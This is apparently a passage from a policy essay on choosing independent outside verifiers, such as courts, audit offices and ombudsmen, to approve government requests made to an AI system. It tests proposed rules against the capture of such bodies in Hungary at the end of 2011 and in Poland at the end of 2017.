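The AI system could require three approvals when a ministry makes a request but only one when a journalist or an opposition party does, which would bring both risks down to 5.0 percent. However, officials can pose as journalists, and an opposition party may control a presidency or a regional police force. For most journalism, it would probably be better to require no approval. A reporter who wants help reading published contracts needs no state body's permission, and a system that sought it would give the government a veto over the reporter's work.

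### The ministry's request in Hungary and Poland

The records of Hungary and Poland allow a rough test. Suppose the interior ministry's request to rank 900 judges for dismissal had arrived in Hungary on December 31, 2011, or in Poland on December 31, 2017. The table shows which bodies were still independent enough to answer honestly.

| Body | Hungary, end of 2011 | Poland, end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
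| Constitutional court | Yes, but closed to most petitioners from the next day | No |
| Highest ordinary court | Yes, until it got a new president the next day | Yes |
| Council responsible for judges | Yes, until a new office took over the next day | Yes, until March 2018 |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection authority | Yes, until it closed that night | Probably |
| Audit office | No | Yes |
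| Prosecution service | No | No |

#### Hungary on New Year's Eve

Hungary's Constitutional Court was still ruling against the government on December 19, 2011, when it annulled several provisions of the new media laws (Lengyel, *Decision of the Constitutional Court on New Media Laws*, 2012). One provision would have forced journalists to reveal confidential sources, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press in 2011* (2012).

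Private citizens, NGOs and individual members of parliament had brought that case. According to Diritti Comparati's *Hungary*, the court could not have decided it after New Year's Eve, when new rules closed this route. Any questions the judges had not reached by then expired, including those about the media supervision system, which Fidesz appointees ran, according to Mérték Media Monitor's *Ruling No. 165/2011. (XII. 20.) AB of the Constitutional Court* (2012). The same judges were on the court on January 1, but far fewer people could petition them.

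Other independent officials lost their posts at the same time. The data protection commissioner, who was well placed to object to the use of 900 judges' files, lost his when his office was closed. The Supreme Court's president, who had criticized the lower retirement age for judges, also had to leave, and a National Judiciary Office replaced the council he led. The new office's president could appoint most judges alone and was married to a leading Fidesz politician, according to a Human Rights Watch statement in Eurasia Review's *Hungary*. Because the change happened overnight, an AI system that consulted the old council on Saturday would have had to consult the new office on Sunday.

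The ombudsman remained and could still refer laws to the Constitutional Court. In April 2013 he asked it to review the Fourth Amendment to the constitution (Human Rights Watch, 2013). That amendment had effectively reversed several of the court's rulings and prevented the judges from revisiting them.

The Hungarian law closest to the ministry's request was the one lowering judges' retirement age from 70 to 62. An AI system could have found a problem without any verifier, because the law removed judges by age and gave nobody a reason to rank them. The court did eventually rule independently on whether the law was constitutional, and annulled the lower age in July 2012, about two weeks after the first judges had to leave. A system that treated the lack of a ruling as permission would have helped the ministry with a law the court later struck down.

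#### Poland two years after the election

By the end of 2017, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal would have ruled the way the government wanted. Wójcik (2018), in *Nations in Transit 2018*, a country report for the American organization Freedom House, wrote that the ruling party had taken over and crippled the Tribunal. The justice minister personally commanded the prosecutors.

Most of the other bodies were still independent, largely because earlier parliaments had chosen the ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, and the heads of the audit office and the data protection authority. Judges elected by other judges still made up most of the judicial council, because President Duda had signed the law replacing them only eleven days before.

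Bodnar would probably have objected. Emerging Europe's *Last man standing* reported that when the government lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age, he said the policy was "not based on merit and real needs". That is an opinion about the government's purpose, which an AI system would have struggled to establish from the text of the law.

Relying on the text of the law would have misled an AI system in some cases. A law in force since August 2017 let the justice minister replace the presidents of ordinary courts, and Human Rights Watch (2017) described the legislation as allowing their removal for any reason. The interior ministry could not have relied on this law, but if the justice ministry had asked an AI system to rank court presidents, the system would have found a published law, a minister with the power to act and a constitutional court willing to approve.

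#### How a unanimity rule would have performed

Suppose the AI system had required approval from all three of the constitutional court, the audit office and the data protection authority. The ministry would probably have failed to get it on both dates, because in each country at least one of the three was still independent. Hungary had lost that protection by the end of 2013, when Fidesz had chosen the leaders of all three. In Poland the audit office never came under the government's control. The shared-cause example therefore describes Hungary much better than Poland.

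Under a rule requiring every verifier to agree, Hungary's audit office could have blocked opposition requests by itself from July 2010 onward, and Poland's Tribunal could have done so from the end of 2016.

### Implications for choosing verifiers

The country records suggest five rules for an AI developer that wants to use outside verifiers, each rated by the strength of its evidence. A "strong" rule needs only proof that something can happen, or has support from outside the country cases. A "moderate" rule worked in some countries and failed in others for reasons that are fairly clear. A "weak" rule has thin or poorly measured evidence.

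| Rule | Grade | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Count appointing powers, not bodies | Strong | Engineering and AI safety work on shared failures, applied here to politics by inference |
| Date every judgment of independence and renew it | Strong | Inference from the country records |
| Do not treat a formally valid ruling as proof of legitimacy | Strong | Inference from the country records |
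| Prefer bodies with staggered terms | Moderate | Inference from the country records |
| Treat a fall in audit or ombudsman independence as an early warning | Weak | V-Dem's ordering study, extended by inference |

#### Appointing powers and staggered terms

Three bodies whose leaders all owe their posts to one party should count as roughly one source. A developer would need to know who chose each body's present leaders and who could replace them this month. At the end of 2017, the leaders of Poland's Tribunal, audit office and ombudsman's office owed their posts to two different majorities in the Sejm, and the new majority could not easily dismiss the old one's appointees. The constitution alone would not show this, because it gave the Sejm a role in choosing the leaders of all three.

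Counting appointments can still mislead about particular people. Marian Banaś in Poland and Luisa Ortega in Venezuela turned against the governments that had appointed them. A developer could not have predicted either break, so it makes sense not to rely on such independence.

Staggered terms help because they keep some of an earlier majority's choices in office. They protected Poland's ombudsman for five years but delayed the capture of the Constitutional Tribunal by only about a year. In Hungary they did little, since Fidesz could add seats, close offices and rewrite the constitution. Staggered terms are therefore useful mainly where no party can change them alone.

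Even then, the protection ends if the government stays in power long enough. About a month after Bodnar's term ended, *The Ombudsman before the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (Wróblewski, 2020) described a request from members of parliament for the Tribunal to end Bodnar's stay in office.

#### Dates and warnings

A list of trusted verifiers that was right on December 31, 2011, would have been wrong about several Hungarian bodies the next day. An entry such as "independent" therefore needs a date. It should also lapse as soon as a party gains a constitutional majority, a body's head is removed early, or the rules on who may petition a court change, since a yearly review would miss most of these events.

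A developer should also revisit its judgments so that it doesn't go on distrusting a court that has been repaired. Hungary's Constitutional Court regained some of its powers in 2026, and Poland holds a parliamentary election in 2027, as Review of Democracy notes.

The capture of an audit body is a less dependable early warning that the courts will be captured too. In Hungary and Venezuela, an audit body was captured years before the top court, but in the United States the courts have not followed, and in Poland the Constitutional Tribunal was captured without that warning.

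The warning sign that Sato and colleagues suggested also depends on a comparison with only seven surviving democracies, and on a rating that combines auditors with prosecutors and ombudsmen. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Independent Supervisory Bodies Report* (2019) scores audit offices, ombudsmen and data protection authorities separately for 41 richer countries, all members of the OECD or EU. A drop in one of those scores is a good reason to look again at the courts, but not enough to start refusing requests.

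#### Valid rulings from captured courts

A formally valid ruling can be weak evidence of legitimacy. Suppose half of a government's disputed laws are constitutional, and there is an even chance that the government controls the court. A captured court upholds every law, while an independent court always decides correctly. If the court upholds a law, the chance that the law is constitutional rises only from 50 to 67 percent. If the court strikes a law down, the law is certainly unconstitutional, because only an independent court would do so.

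Actual courts don't fit this pattern exactly, but a ruling against the government from a court whose independence is in doubt still deserves much more weight than a ruling in its favor. The Turkish Constitutional Court's ruling for Can Atalay, for example, was more convincing because the governing camp had chosen all the judges.

The rule applies when a ministry cites a favorable ruling to justify an act that would otherwise look like a seizure of power. It does not allow an AI system to ignore courts whenever it distrusts them. If a court forbids an action, the system has a reason to stop even if the judges are not independent, since going ahead could expose people to legal penalties. The exception is when a captured court forbids something the opposition or the press is entitled to do. Obeying that ruling may help the government silence its critics, so the system would need other evidence.

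### Objections to the evidence

The six countries were chosen because their oversight bodies came under attack, so they cannot be used to estimate the probabilities in the arithmetic. Nobody knows whether the chance of a shared cause in a given democracy is 5 percent, 1 percent or much less. This objection most weakens the two rules that depend on how often something happens, the early warning and the preference for staggered terms. It has little effect on the advice about dates and valid rulings, because one night in Hungary is enough to show that several bodies can change hands at once.

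Another objection is that yearly expert ratings arrive too late. El Salvador's assembly removed the constitutional judges on May 1, 2021, but V-Dem did not publish its data for that year until the spring of 2022. Similarly, in Wójcik's report for Freedom House, Poland's rating for judicial independence worsened from 3.25 to 4.25, on a scale where higher numbers are worse. The report covered 2017 but came out in 2018, so anyone checking on December 31, 2017, would have found the older, better rating.

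Developers could instead follow the events themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) describes the flawed appointment of a new president to Poland's Tribunal in December 2016. The judges' assembly met on the day it was called, with one of the 15 judges absent. Eight of the 14 present refused to vote because they wanted to wait for the absent judge, and the candidates went forward without majority support. The EU court ruled on this nine years later, but the facts were available within days. Developers would then use ratings to check their reading of events, not as its main source.

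Oversight bodies and AI verifiers may be too different to compare. This is the hardest objection to answer with evidence, because very few AI verifiers exist and there is no long record of governments capturing them. A foreign or private verifier might resist pressure better than a national audit office whose budget the government controls, but it might also give way faster if losing one contract could bankrupt it.

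The engineering comparison is imperfect because governments, unlike floods, choose their targets. A government would have more reason to capture an obscure office once AI systems began to depend on that office's approval, so an estimate of the risk based on the past could be too low. The arithmetic holds for any group of verifiers with a shared cause of failure, but whether a particular group has one depends on its owners, funders and licenses, and cannot be inferred from Hungary's history.

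### Who decides that a court is captured

All five rules require somebody to judge whether a body is independent. If an AI developer makes that judgment, a private company is taking a position on the central political dispute of some countries, and Poland is an example of how hard it would be to stay neutral.

In late November 2026, the judges elected by Donald Tusk's coalition suspended the Constitutional Tribunal's head, Bogdan Święczkowski, for 12 months. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, welcomed the decision, and Święczkowski called the judges "robed usurpers", according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). A developer that had listed "the Tribunal" as a verifier would have had to decide whose answers to accept.

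A developer that deferred to European institutions would settle only part of the question. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the Tribunal was not independent, and the European Commission has backed the Polish parliament's right to appoint new judges, as Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026) reported. Neither position establishes that the new judges could lawfully suspend Święczkowski. Law and Justice, which rejects the government's case, would see the developer as having taken the government's side. Szczerbiak describes the conflict as one over "who defines constitutional legitimacy", and a company has no obvious claim to define it.

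The developer could instead treat any disputed court as unable to answer, but this would reward whoever started the dispute. In March 2016 the Tribunal was still independent, and the government was disputing its rulings. A system that disregarded the Tribunal then would have lost an honest answer when it was most useful. Accepting every court's rulings at face value is not neutral either, because it favors any government that has captured a court.

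Publishing the tests in advance and applying them to every government would be more defensible. The tests could check whether a judge took a seat that someone else already lawfully held, whether a majority ended terms early, and whether the opposition had any say in the appointments. In Poland, they would have flagged the three understudy judges in 2015. They would also have flagged the new majority's appointments in 2026, since the opposition had little say in them, and a separate test on oaths would have marked five of the eight judges as disputed. In Hungary, the tests would have flagged early removals by both Fidesz and Tisza.

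Applying the same tests to both sides does not make their conduct equivalent. A developer would still have to decide whether repairing a captured court excuses departing from the usual procedure. But outsiders could see which test a court had failed, when, and on what evidence, and the court's defenders could contest the finding before an AI system relied on it.
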